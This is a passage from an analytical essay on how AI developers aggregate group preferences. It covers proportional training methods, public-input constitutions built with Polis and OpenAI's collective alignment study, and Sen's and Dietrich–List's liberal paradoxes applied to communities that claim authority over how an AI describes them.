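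In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) show how to avoid this by rescaling each person's rewards to run from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best. If the developer does the same for groups, the model goes back to explaining half the time. Alamdari and colleagues prefer methods that use only each person's ranking of the possible behaviours, which rescaling can't affect. One such method, the proportional veto, lets groups block options in proportion to their size.

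A developer could instead maximise average welfare but limit how much any group may lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive such limits and treat the worst-off rule as a special case. If losses are measured from their coin flip, a limit of zero loss for the members would still allow an explanation of the ceremony half the time. Full protection would require guaranteeing the members a gain of 1.1, the largest they could get. Such a limit may also be hard to enforce. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that when developers build a constraint into training as a penalty, it can fail without anyone noticing.

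### Behaving in proportion to the population

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object instead that if 51% of people prefer one response and 49% another, standard training without a penalty for drift gives the first response every time. They want the model to give each response about as often as people rank it first. A developer could achieve this exactly by picking a rater at random for each conversation and following her first choice, but a developer with only pairwise comparisons doesn't know everyone's first choice.

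Their method finds an upper limit for each response instead. The share of people who rank a response first can't be larger than the share who prefer it to its strongest rival. If u is that limit, then

probability of giving a response = its u / the sum of u over all responses

With only two responses, the result is exactly proportional, so the model would explain the ceremony 86.8% of the time and refer the user 13.2%. With the three responses in the earlier example, the limits are 51.5%, 48.5% and 13.2%, so the model would give the full explanation 45.5% of the time, the published account 42.8% and the referral 11.7%. The model would give the published account more often than 35.3%, the share of people who rank it first, because comparisons alone can't rule out that a larger share do.

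The method needs no group labels, so the developer doesn't have to decide who belongs to the community. It also limits what a group can gain by lying. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, dishonest groups gained 6.1 percentage points on average under standard training and less than 0.1 under one setting of the new method.

More proportional training made the picks less popular. In the same test, people preferred standard training's picks to a random film 77.8% of the time, but some films that people ranked first were never picked. With the most proportional setting, people preferred the picks only 59.9% of the time, but every film was picked at least 49% as often as its supporters' share would require. The results were weaker for a small language model that Kim and colleagues trained to name favourite colours. The most under-represented colour came up only about 9% as often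 as it should have, although the figure for the standard method was close to zero.

Proportional behaviour suits choices that people can share over time. If 4% of listeners want songs in a minority language, a music service can play such songs 4% of the time, and those listeners get something they value. Proportional behaviour doesn't protect restricted knowledge, because a single disclosure can defeat the purpose of every refusal. If the 40 members were the only people who preferred the referral, a proportional model would refer users to the community 4% of the time and explain the ceremony the other 96% of the time, so a user who got the referral could ask again and probably get the explanation.

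Much higher rates of refusal have the same weakness. If a model explained the ceremony half the time and ten users asked about it, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one of them got the explanation. If it refused 99% of the time and a hundred users asked, the chance would still be about 63%, and a single user who got the explanation could post it online. The community gets what it asked for only if the model reliably refuses, and a proportional rule produces such a model only if everybody on the panel wants it.

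### What the developer has to decide first

Zhong and colleagues treat the set of groups, their weights and which preferences are admissible as "externally specified". This is reasonable for a statistical method, and it makes explicit a choice that is hidden in pooled training. But a community that claims authority disputes those inputs. Its members may accept that the developer has measured everyone's preferences perfectly and still object to counting outsiders' preferences about the ceremony.

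If the developer accepts that objection, it has little left to aggregate. It can ask the community's own institutions which response to give and train the model to give it, whatever the other 960 people prefer. If it rejects the objection, it can still use weights, a worst-off rule or proportional behaviour to make the community's preferences count for more. It cannot use any of these methods to decide whether to accept the objection.

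## How public-input constitutions have treated groups

Unlike a reward model trained on people's ratings, a constitution is a text that a community can search for its own concerns. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people how their models should behave. In both exercises, people took part only as individuals, not collectively as communities.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, invited Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company that balanced the sample by age, gender, income and region (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They could not balance it by race because the company's tools didn't track race. Participants also had to be familiar with generative AI, because people unfamiliar with it had often submitted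 off-topic statements in the pilots.

Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the project's organisers considered starting with networks such as Black in AI and LatinX in AI and recruiting outwards from there. They chose a national sample as a manageable first step. This meant they had decided, before anyone had voted, to count agreement among American adults in general.

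Participants used Polis, an open-source tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Nobody can reply to a statement. The organisers supplied 21 seed statements and asked each person to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP removed statements that were hateful, duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.

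Even if every vote had gone to a surviving statement, each statement would have received only about 139 votes on average. A community that made up 4% of the panel would have cast five or six of those, too few to tell what most of its members thought. A statement in favour of community authority might not have survived moderation either. The organisers dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. They could have dropped a rule that the AI should ask a nation before describing its ceremonies for the same reason.

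### Group-aware consensus

Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions in which the rows differ most, turns the table into a two-dimensional map. A clustering algorithm then uses the map to sort participants who voted alike into opinion groups, and in this case it found two.

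Each statement gets a score called group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees) × … for every opinion group

The shares are estimates, because most people vote on only some of the statements. Strong dissent in one group lowers the score, however small the group. If 95% of a large group and 40% of a small one agree with a statement, its score is 0.38. Huang and colleagues chose the measure partly because it helps protect minorities from the majority.

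Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The organisers had no principled way to choose a cut-off, so they matched the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, which was 95. They took the highest-scoring statements until these contained 95 ideas, which put the effective cut-off at 0.723. With two opinion groups, a statement reaches that score if 85% of each group agrees. With three groups, each would need about 90%, and with five, about 94%. A fixed cut-off therefore becomes harder to reach whenever the software finds another group.

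### The panel example under this rule

Suppose the developer in the panel example uses Polis with the same cut-off, and the software finds two opinion groups of 500, each with 20 members of the community. Support for the ceremonies rule is 86.8% in both groups, so the rule passes. The table compares this with other possibilities.

| Opinion groups | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
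| Two groups of 500, with 20 members in each | 0.868 × 0.868 | 0.753 | Passes |
| The same groups, but all 40 members object | 0.864 × 0.864 | 0.746 | Passes |
| Two groups of 500, with all 40 members in one | 0.836 × 0.9 | 0.752 | Passes |
| Two groups of 480 outsiders, with the community as a third group | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.081 | Fails |

Each person's vote is the same in the first, third and fourth rows, so the choice of groups decides the outcome. If the members are spread evenly across the opinion groups, the rule passes even when they all object. Putting them all in one opinion group barely helps, because it also contains 460 outsiders. Their opposition would defeat the rule only if that group shrank to about 330 people.

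When the community counts as a group of its own, the protection goes too far. The rule needs the support of 36 of the 40 members, so any five can block it against the wishes of the other 35. A community that claims authority over itself wants power as a body, but this arrangement gives that power to a few individuals.

### Whether clustering would find the community

Polis groups people by their votes on all the statements, and the rule about ceremonies might be one statement among 275. Community members who disagree with one another about free speech, politeness and medical advice would be scattered across the map. Forty people who differ from the rest on a few statements also add little to the overall variation in votes, so the map would mostly reflect divisions that run through the whole panel.

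Missing votes make this worse. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) explains that Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. A member who never saw the ceremonies rule would therefore appear on the map with the panel's average opinion of it. The paper also notes that principal component analysis was not designed for such votes, and that clustering can put people in a group whose centre is far from their views. It recommends "fair clustering" algorithms, which try to represent everyone's attitudes more evenly. These might place the members better, but they would still produce opinion groups, not communities.

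The software also limits the number of groups. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each and found that the tool can report only two to five groups. Of the 114 conversations for which the number of groups was recorded, 85 had two. The United States alone has more than 570 federally recognised tribes, so most communities could never be a group of their own, however distinctively they voted.

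Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, and each update starts from the last one, so the result depends partly on the order of the votes. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups matched Polis's in only 70 of 112 conversations, and in the rest the recalculated number was usually higher. Gelauff does not claim the recalculated numbers are more correct. But splitting an opinion group in two can never raise a statement's score and usually lowers it, so the order of voting could affect which principles get into a constitution.

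A community's own proposals may also reach few people. Polis chooses the next statement to show by a weighted lottery, and statements that people pass on get less weight. Under the formula that Gelauff reconstructs from the source code, a statement on which the first five voters all pass is about 1,300 times less likely to come up next than one on which all five agree, other things being equal. Outsiders have good reason to pass on a statement about a small community they have never heard of. Polis used this formula from 2018 to 2025, including during Anthropic's project.

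An organiser can name the groups in advance instead of using clustering. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) measured support for three AI policies within groups defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party, and reported the lowest group figure for each policy. Overall support was 75–81%, and the lowest group figures were 70–75%. If the community in the panel example were one of the named groups, the ceremonies rule's lowest figure would be 10%. If the organiser instead put the community's 40 members in a 200-person category labelled "other religion", and the other 160 voted like other outsiders, support in that category would be 74%, and the rule would look as widely acceptable as those policies.

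### Which statements about groups passed

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* contains 75 principles. One favours the response that is most understanding of people with disabilities and most accessible to them. The organisers made this principle by merging three similar statements. Other principles support equal treatment, discourage racism and sexism, and encourage acceptance of people of different races, religions and sexual orientations.

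Two seed statements that went further failed. One called for the AI to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and the other called for it to actively address and rectify historical injustices. The final list also omits a seed statement about respecting non-Western perspectives. A statement against training AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion failed for lack of overall support, so the panel did not favour the opposite view either.

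*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the view that Americans accept equal respect for groups but reject priority for any of them. It uses the project's votes to identify the 20 statements with the most agreement, which include disability access, and the 20 with the most disagreement, which include both failed seeds. But a statement could make the second list without most people rejecting it. The list includes a statement that the AI should balance all sides of controversial political issues, which few people are likely to oppose outright.

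The wording may also have mattered. The organisers wrote the two failed seed statements and labelled them as potentially controversial. In Gelauff's collection, 29.4% of votes on organisers' opening statements were disagreements, compared with 17.0% of votes on participants' statements. A participant who had put the same concern in plainer language might have won more support.

Anthropic's own constitution at the time had 58 principles, including four against harming or offending people from non-Western or less industrialised backgrounds. The public's list has no equivalent, which is unsurprising because people in other countries had no votes. On this point the company's staff did more for absent groups than the public process did, which counts against the assumption that wider participation always serves minorities better.

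Neither document gives a community any say over questions about itself. The closest principles in the public's list protect the privacy and personal boundaries of individuals.

### Training a model on the public's principles

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The "Public" model used the panel's principles, and the "Standard" model used Anthropic's. During training, an AI grader compared two responses to a prompt and picked the one that better fit a principle from the model's constitution.

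The two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The clearest difference was in social bias, which the researchers measured with questions that can't be answered from the information given. For example, a model might be given a short story about a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi, then asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. Picking the grandfather indicates bias, because the correct answer is that the story doesn't include that information.

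The Public model was less biased on all nine dimensions in the test, including disability, race and religion. Anthropic describes the difference as clear but small. It was largest for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the accessibility principle may explain the result for disability. But no principle in the list mentions physical appearance, so a more general difference between the constitutions may explain both results.

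When Anthropic released its commercial model Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. This is a gain for disabled users, but it does not show that disabled people asked for the principle. The researchers did not break the votes down by demographic group, citing privacy and the risk of appearing to speak for particular groups. Their caution is reasonable, but it means nobody knows how the disabled participants voted on the principle.

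A principle can also pass the vote and still have little effect. In their own experiments, Kyrychenko and colleagues found that trained models followed principles about what to avoid better than principles about what to do. More than half of the public's principles, including the one about disability access, are about what to do.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI published its collective alignment study in August 2025. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third of the participants in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and explained the rankings. Participants did not see the Model Spec or vote on rules.

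An AI model called the Model Spec Ranker then ranked the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec itself.

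An average agreement of 80% is weak evidence of how often a small community agreed with the ranker. If 4% of participants disagreed with it every time and everyone else agreed with it 83% of the time, the average would still be about 80%.

The study concentrated on preferences "shared across the crowd". OpenAI left disagreements among participants to future research, which might lead to several sets of defaults instead of one. A community's wish to have its ceremonies treated differently would be one of those disagreements. In the panel example, members could register their objection only if OpenAI included a prompt about ceremonies, and even then 36 unusual rankings among 1,000 would not look like a preference of the crowd.

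OpenAI also kept control over what to do with the proposed amendments. Staff weighed them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that participants had not been asked to consider, such as large-scale political manipulation. The more authority a rule has in the Spec, the less likely OpenAI is to change it in response to public input. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, which it lists among the study's limitations.

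Anthropic's panel had more control over the text than OpenAI's participants did, since its highest-scoring statements became principles with little rewording, but that text governed a research model. OpenAI's participants influenced the document that guides a product used by hundreds of millions of people, though only as far as the company's reviewers allowed.

### Whether the result is a consensus

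Huang and colleagues took the high agreement as a sign that public participation could bridge partisan divides. Some of that agreement is normal for Polis. In Gelauff's collection, 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. Polis also picks the next statement to show at random, favouring statements that people have already agreed with.

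In *Computing consensus*, the linguistic anthropologist Janet Connor (2026) objects to the word "consensus" for what Polis finds. She argues that people ordinarily reach a consensus by talking, whereas Polis finds a pattern in the separate votes of people who never answer one another. She describes a Dutch civic association that tried Polis once and gave it up. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, could see no substantive connection between the statements Polis had identified as points of consensus.

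Connor found no other public criticism like his, and she relied mainly on press coverage and the developers' statements, so her article is weak evidence about how most users feel. Gelauff cites stronger evidence from a randomised trial, in which participants felt better represented by a summary from a social choice algorithm than by one from Polis.

Her conceptual point holds however many users are satisfied. A high score means that most people in each opinion group separately accept a statement. A developer can't treat that as community consent, because it doesn't mean that anyone has explained the statement to a community, heard the community's conditions or reached an agreement with it. Tools that let people criticise a draft, such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, add some exchange between participants, but those participants are still individuals.

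A low group-aware consensus score means that some sizeable group of participants objects to the statement, and the developer should find out why. A high score is much less informative, because a small community's objection can go undetected when its members are counted within larger groups.

### Studies that begin with a community

Some researchers start with groups whose views tend to carry little weight in a national panel. For STELA, published in 2024, Stevie Bergman and colleagues at Google DeepMind held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. Participants discussed examples of a language model's output, which helped bring out expectations they might not have thought to write down as rules. The method gives a developer reasons as well as votes, but STELA gave none of the groups power over a model that the public uses.

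Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues reported in 2023 on 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people questioned a chatbot about disability. The participants rarely found its answers openly offensive, but they noticed subtler stereotypes, such as disabled people who exist to inspire others or who need a non-disabled person to rescue them. The public constitution's call for understanding and accessibility would not necessarily rule these out. A grader unfamiliar with the objection to inspirational stories could easily judge one to be the most understanding response.

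In these studies, the company or the researchers decide what to do with the findings. DisaBench went a little further by giving its disabled contributors a veto, but the veto covered only the contents of a test, and the contributors did not write principles for training a model.

Communities have also drafted principles on their own initiative. The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) grew out of workshops in Hawaii with participants from Indigenous communities in New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific. It offers guidelines for designing AI around Indigenous values but does not claim to represent a single Indigenous view, because Indigenous knowledge belongs to particular places and peoples. A developer that adopted it as the Indigenous constitution would ignore one of its main points.

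### A constitution written by the community

CIP hoped that communities around the world would build on its work with Anthropic and train models for their own needs. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a policy memo about the project, likewise says that the method can be tailored to specific communities. But the training was difficult at the time, and Anthropic wrote in its blog post that the team might not have managed it without close help from the people who invented the method.

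Later work suggests that a community would not need a long document. Kyrychenko and colleagues used a statistical method to reduce Anthropic's 58 principles to 15, and published their tools. A model trained on the shorter list still performed well on safety, reasoning and mathematics. The 15 include all four principles about non-Western and less industrialised audiences, which the American panel's list lacks.

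A community that adopted Polis along with the training method would face the grouping problem within its own membership. Suppose the 40 members vote among themselves on a replacement rule that the AI give only the community's published account of a ceremony, and 36 approve. If the software splits them into two groups of 20, each with two dissenters, the score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the rule passes. If it puts the four dissenters in a group of their own, the score falls to nearly zero and the rule fails. A council that decides by majority, or by discussion until nobody objects, may have good reasons to keep its own procedure.

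A model trained on the community's constitution would mainly help people who chose to use it. Like personalisation, it would not change a general chatbot's answers to everyone else.

### What developers' current documents provide

The general models still follow documents the companies control. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies to the company's mainline models for general use, but not to some specialised models that don't fully fit it. This exception could cover a model built with a particular community.

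OpenAI says that public feedback and its collective alignment work have influenced the Model Spec, and that this feedback has led to many changes since the first version in 2024. Anyone can read the text and criticise it, so a community can object to specific wording. But OpenAI's staff decide the final wording, and no outside community has a formal part in the decision.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this kind of gap a "political community deficit". In a passage quoted by the blog Open Thinkering, he argues that private constitutions improve transparency but do not create genuine democratic legitimacy. His criticism of the companies is persuasive, but it leaves open which political community should fill the gap. A national vote might give a constitution more legitimacy among Americans in general, but a self-governing nation would not necessarily see it as more legitimate.

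## Giving communities the final say on questions about themselves

A community that doesn't accept a national vote may ask for the final say on questions about itself. A developer can grant this to one community without contradiction. In the panel example, the developer would adopt the community's answer about its own ceremonies and let the whole panel settle whatever that answer leaves open. Giving a second community the same power can cause problems, because the two communities' decisions can together conflict with something everybody accepts, including their own members. The economist Amartya Sen described a version of this problem in 1970, using an example with two people and a novel.

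### Sen's liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) starts from a common complaint that majority rule is illiberal. If you want pink walls, you should be able to have them, even if most of the community would prefer white. Sen turned this idea into the very weak condition that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options. The two options in each pair are meant to differ only in a private matter, such as the colour of that person's own walls.

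In his example, Prude and Lewd have a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather Prude had to.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

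When the choice is between one man reading the book and nobody reading it, that man gets to decide. Lewd would choose to read it, so society must rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". Prude would choose not to, so society must rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it". If society also respects preferences that everyone shares, which economists call the Pareto principle, its ranking is circular, with every option ranked below another.

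Sen proved that any rule satisfying both his condition and the Pareto principle produces such circles for some set of preferences.

### Expert rights and liberal rights

Specifying values often means accepting or rejecting statements rather than ranking options. Judgment aggregation is a way of finding collective answers to yes-or-no questions when some answers limit others (Slavkovik, 2016, *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*). *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2008) extends Sen's result to this setting.

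Even majority voting can produce inconsistent conclusions. Suppose a court must rule against a defendant if there was a contract and he broke it. One judge accepts both points, one accepts only the contract, and one accepts only the breach. One majority finds a contract and another finds a breach, but two of the three judges rule for the defendant.

Dietrich and List ask what happens when some people have the final say on some questions. They may have it because they know more (an expert right) or because the matter particularly affects them (a liberal right). Accepting a statement means believing it in the first case and wanting it to be true in the second.

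One example of expert rights is a committee on climate change. Half its members are experts on whether emissions are above a critical threshold, and the other half on whether emissions above that threshold would cause global warming.

| | Emissions are above the threshold | If they are, there will be warming | There will be warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on emissions | Yes | No | No |
| Experts on the effect | No | Yes | No |

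Each half of the committee holds consistent views. If the committee defers to its experts, it accepts the first two statements, which together imply warming. But every member rejects warming, so the committee must overrule either some of its experts or its members' unanimous view.

Dietrich and List illustrate a conflict over liberal rights with two men, Lewd and Prude, who each have a copy of the same book. Lewd wants to read his and Prude doesn't. But both want Prude to read the book if Lewd does. Lewd would enjoy Prude's disgust, and Prude would want to know what Lewd had been exposed to. Society can't let each man decide about his own reading and also honour their shared wish, because Lewd would read the book and Prude wouldn't.

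### The theorem and its proof

Dietrich and List's definition of a group's final say requires only that the collective answer be yes if all the group's members say yes, and no if they all say no. If the members disagree, either answer is allowed. This weak definition makes the theorem stronger, because a group with any greater power, such as deciding by majority vote, also has this one.

They also need a way to describe how questions are related. Take two statements, p and q. They are **conditionally dependent** if there is an answer to p, an answer to q and a set Y of other judgments such that

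- Y is consistent with the answer to p,
- Y is consistent with the answer to q, and
- Y is not consistent with both answers together.

A list of questions is **connected** if every two statements on it are conditionally dependent. The climate committee's list is connected. For instance, a person who denies there will be warming can consistently accept either of the other two statements, but not both.

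The theorem states that if the questions are connected, no aggregation rule can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of complete and consistent individual answers,
- always give a consistent collective result,
- give two groups with no members in common the final say on at least one question each, and
- satisfy the unanimity principle, so that the collective accepts whatever every individual accepts.

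The proof is short.

1. Suppose one group has the final say on p and the other on q. Because the questions are connected, there is an answer to p, an answer to q and a set Y that fits with either answer but not with both.
2. Let everyone in the first group give that answer to p and accept Y. Let everyone in the second group give that answer to q and accept Y. Everyone else accepts Y and gives one of the two answers. Each person's views are consistent.
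3. The collective must adopt the first group's answer to p and the second group's answer to q. It must also accept Y, because everybody does.
4. These judgments can't all hold together, so the collective result is inconsistent.

If the questions are not connected, some rule meets all four requirements. But two groups can still run into the conflict if the questions they control are conditionally dependent.

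### Two communities and one valley

Suppose a hill community and a river community each believe their own ancestors were the first people to live in the same valley. The two accounts can't both be true. An AI developer gives each community the final say on whether the AI states that community's account as fact. The developer then asks a new panel of 1,000 people, including 40 from each community, which statements about the AI they want to be true.

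| | The AI states the hill account as fact | The AI states the river account as fact | The AI never states two conflicting accounts as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hill members | Yes | No | Yes |
| 40 river members | No | Yes | Yes |
| 920 outsiders | No | No | Yes |
| Collective answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each participant's answers are consistent. The hill members want the AI to state only their account, the river members want it to state only theirs, and the outsiders want it to state neither. But the collective answers are inconsistent, because an AI that states both accounts as fact breaks the third rule, which is Y in the proof.

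The AI could state both communities' accounts, so their final says don't conflict directly. The contradiction appears only when the developer adds the standard that everyone accepts. If both communities had the final say on the same question, such as whether the AI may explain a ceremony they share, their powers could clash even without that standard. In *Consistent rights on property spaces*, Kretz (2021) treats respect for unanimous preferences as another right, held by society as a whole. On this view, three parties hold rights in the valley, and any two of their rights could be respected together, but not all three.

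Majority voting would avoid this contradiction. Nobody who accepts the third rule can consistently want the AI to state both accounts, so the two accounts can't both win a majority. In this case neither would, so the AI would state neither as fact. The resulting rule would be coherent, but the communities would have no authority over it.

The theorem also covers a developer that adopts every rule with at least 95% support, since that developer would adopt any rule with 100% support. The unanimity principle therefore matters even if 1,000 people never all agree on a rule. With a 95% threshold, the contradiction in the valley example would remain even if 50 outsiders rejected the third rule.

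A developer can write contradictory rules into a constitution without noticing. The trained model would still answer a user who asked about the valley, perhaps with the hill account in one conversation and the river account in the next. The details of training would then settle a question on which both communities supposedly had the final say.

### When a veto amounts to the final say

Giving a community a veto, rather than letting it choose the result, doesn't avoid the problem if the collective must answer every question. Dietrich and List show that their theorem still holds in that case. When a question has only two answers, a group that can block either one can force the other. If the hill community may block "the AI doesn't state our account as fact", and the developer can't leave the question open, the AI has to state the account as fact.

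A constitution can leave a question open, but in any given conversation the model either states a community's account of itself as fact or doesn't. Vetoing one option forces the other, so a community that could veto either would have as much power over the model's behaviour as if it had the final say.

A veto that works in only one direction is safer. If each community could only stop the AI from stating an account as fact, the strictest outcome would be an AI that states neither as fact, which is consistent with the third rule. The veto in the panel example works this way, provided the community can block full explanations of its ceremonies but not a refusal to explain them.

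### Deferring or withholding judgment

The theorem requires a rule that works for every combination of views, so its conclusion may not hold if the problematic combinations never occur. Dietrich and List prove that a suitable rule exists if, in every combination that does occur, at least one person defers to the others on the questions those others control.

This does little to help the valley, even though it sounds undemanding. An outsider who deferred to both communities would want the AI to state both accounts as fact. To be consistent, she would have to reject the third rule, which would then no longer be unanimous. The aggregation rule in Dietrich and List's proof copies all the answers of one person who defers, so the AI would contradict itself because 1 participant in 1,000 was willing to let it. That is enough to prove that such a rule exists, but no developer would want to use it.

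Withholding judgment has a similar drawback. Dietrich and List call a person tolerant if her views are compatible with whatever the others decide on the questions they control. To meet this condition, an outsider must skip the first two questions and also give up the third rule, since it is incompatible with a yes from both communities. Many outsiders have no opinion about who reached the valley first, and a tool such as Polis would let them pass on that question, but far fewer would have no opinion about whether an AI may contradict itself.

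Either escape could keep the third rule if one of the communities stopped insisting on its own account. Some communities might do this to keep the peace with their neighbours. But a developer can't count on that, and a community would have reason to resent a scheme that works only when it stays quiet.

There is also a principled reason not to rely on other people's attitudes. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican idea of freedom, on which a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if nobody does. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that this kind of freedom faces its own version of Sen's paradox, and that this version is not easy to escape by restricting people's views. A self-governing nation is likely to object to authority that lasts only as long as its neighbours happen to be deferential, because it would hold that authority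 by their permission.

### Keeping the questions apart

A developer has more control over which questions it gives communities the final say on. Dietrich and List prove that giving parties the final say is always compatible with respecting unanimous agreement if no question one party controls is conditionally dependent on a question another controls. They compare this to people each living on their own desert island, and think such cases are rare.

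Peter Hammond is similarly pessimistic in *Social Choice with Individual and Group Rights* (1995). He finds that, apart from rare special cases, everyone's individual rights can be respected only if those rights cover independent matters and each person is indifferent to how others use theirs. The hill members are not indifferent to what the AI says about the river people's ancestors.

Still, the developer could let each community decide how the AI reports the account as that community's own, rather than whether the AI states it as fact. The hill community might want the AI to use its exact words, while the river community might allow only a short summary. The AI can do both without stating either account as fact. If archaeologists have found evidence of the valley's first inhabitants, the AI can report that too, under the ordinary rules for factual questions.

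For rules of model behaviour, the most promising option is to let a community word its own account and have the AI attribute that account to the community. But a community that regards its account as simply true may feel insulted when an AI introduces it with "the hill people say", because it wanted the AI to endorse the account.

The developer also has to check the redrawn questions against the rest of the constitution. Suppose everyone wants the AI to answer questions about history in one short paragraph, and the two reports don't both fit. The questions are then connected again, this time by a rule about length that mentions no community. This could happen in many places in a constitution with hundreds of general rules, and each revision could add more.

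Describing the world in different terms may keep the communities' rival accounts from contradicting each other, but it doesn't guarantee harmony. By "first people", the hill community might mean the first whom the valley's spirits accepted, while the river community means the first who farmed there. Zamora Bonilla, writing for the website Mapping Ignorance, reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that rights can conflict with unanimous preferences even when people see the world differently.

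### Letting a right lapse

Dietrich and List also consider a final say that holds only when it doesn't conflict with other rights or with unanimous judgments. They cite Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees's suggestion that other considerations may sometimes override a right, and that some rights are harder to override than others.

If both communities' rights lapsed in the valley, the AI would state neither account as fact. That is sensible, but it makes the final say easy to lose. Either community could cancel the other's right by insisting on an incompatible account, whether or not its members believed it.

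If only one right lapses, someone has to decide which one. Giving priority to the earlier claim would favor whichever community contacted the developer first. Letting the developer choose case by case would give the developer the final say.

Giving communities the final say on questions about themselves is more plausible if they agree in advance on what happens when their claims conflict. Two neighbouring peoples might both accept that the AI will report both accounts and endorse neither, even though each would prefer that it endorse their own. Someone would still have to judge whether two accounts really conflict, and neither community is likely to trust the other, or the developer, to do that.

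### Accuracy and liberty

If none of these escapes works, the developer has to limit either the rights to a final say or the unanimity principle. Dietrich and List argue that the choice depends partly on the kind of right. For a liberal right, it is a normative choice about how much individual liberty matters compared with democratic decision-making. For an expert right over a true-or-false statement, it also depends on which procedure is right more often. That depends on how competent the experts and the others are, and on whether their judgments are independent.

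In the climate example, the experts should probably prevail. Suppose each half of the committee is right about its own question 90% of the time. Then the chance that both halves are right is at least 80%, and if they are, there will be warming. The unanimous vote against warming is weak evidence, because each half reaches it by disagreeing with the other half about the other half's area of expertise.

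The valley case is different if the question is who lived there first, because the two communities can't both be right. Accepting both accounts would guarantee an error, even though members of each community may well know things about their own past that outsiders don't. Here the unanimous judgment should prevail, and the developer should weigh each community's testimony along with the other evidence.

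When a liberal right conflicts with a unanimous preference, it matters why everyone agrees. Sen argued in a later paper that society may sometimes overrule such a preference to protect the right, which is easiest to accept when the preference is meddlesome. Prude and Lewd agree that Prude should read the book instead of Lewd, but only because each has opinions about what the other reads. The panel's agreement that an AI should not contradict itself doesn't come from a wish to meddle in either community's affairs, so a developer would need a much stronger reason to overrule it.

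The communities' liberal rights are also weak on this question. A community that owns a story has a good claim to decide who may tell it and how. But having an AI endorse the story to millions of people is not a private matter, especially when the story contradicts the neighbours' account of themselves.

### Probabilities instead of facts

An AI could give a probability for each account instead of stating either as fact. This reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove the conflict. Herzberg (2017), in *Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity*, proved that the paradox also holds for rules that combine people's probabilities into a single collective set.

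Suppose the hill members are 90% sure that their ancestors came first, and the river members are 90% sure that theirs did. Everyone agrees that they can't both be right. If the developer gives each community the final say on the probability of its own account, the AI has to assign 90% to each, but the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

Averaging the two communities' figures would give a coherent answer, such as 50% each if each community gives its rival 10%, but neither community would have the final say. Herzberg's solutions are similar to those of Dietrich and List. The developer can either exclude combinations of views in which rights could conflict or avoid lists of questions in which every question depends on all the others.

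### Rights as permitted actions

Some critics think the paradox arises from a mistaken idea of what a right is. Sen represents a right as a link between what a person prefers and what society chooses. *Individual Rights Revisited* (Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, 1992) argues that this view often conflicts with how people ordinarily think of rights, and prefers to describe a right by the actions a person may take and others must not prevent.

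Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, retell the critics' main example. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue shirt. The first wants their shirts to match, and the second wants them to differ. Neither knows what the other prefers, so each picks the shirt that avoids his own worst outcome. Given the preferences in the example, both end up in white, though the second would rather wear blue if the first is in white. On Sen's definition, society may have violated the second person's right, because he prefers another outcome that differs only in the color of his own shirt, even though he chose that shirt himself and nobody interfered.

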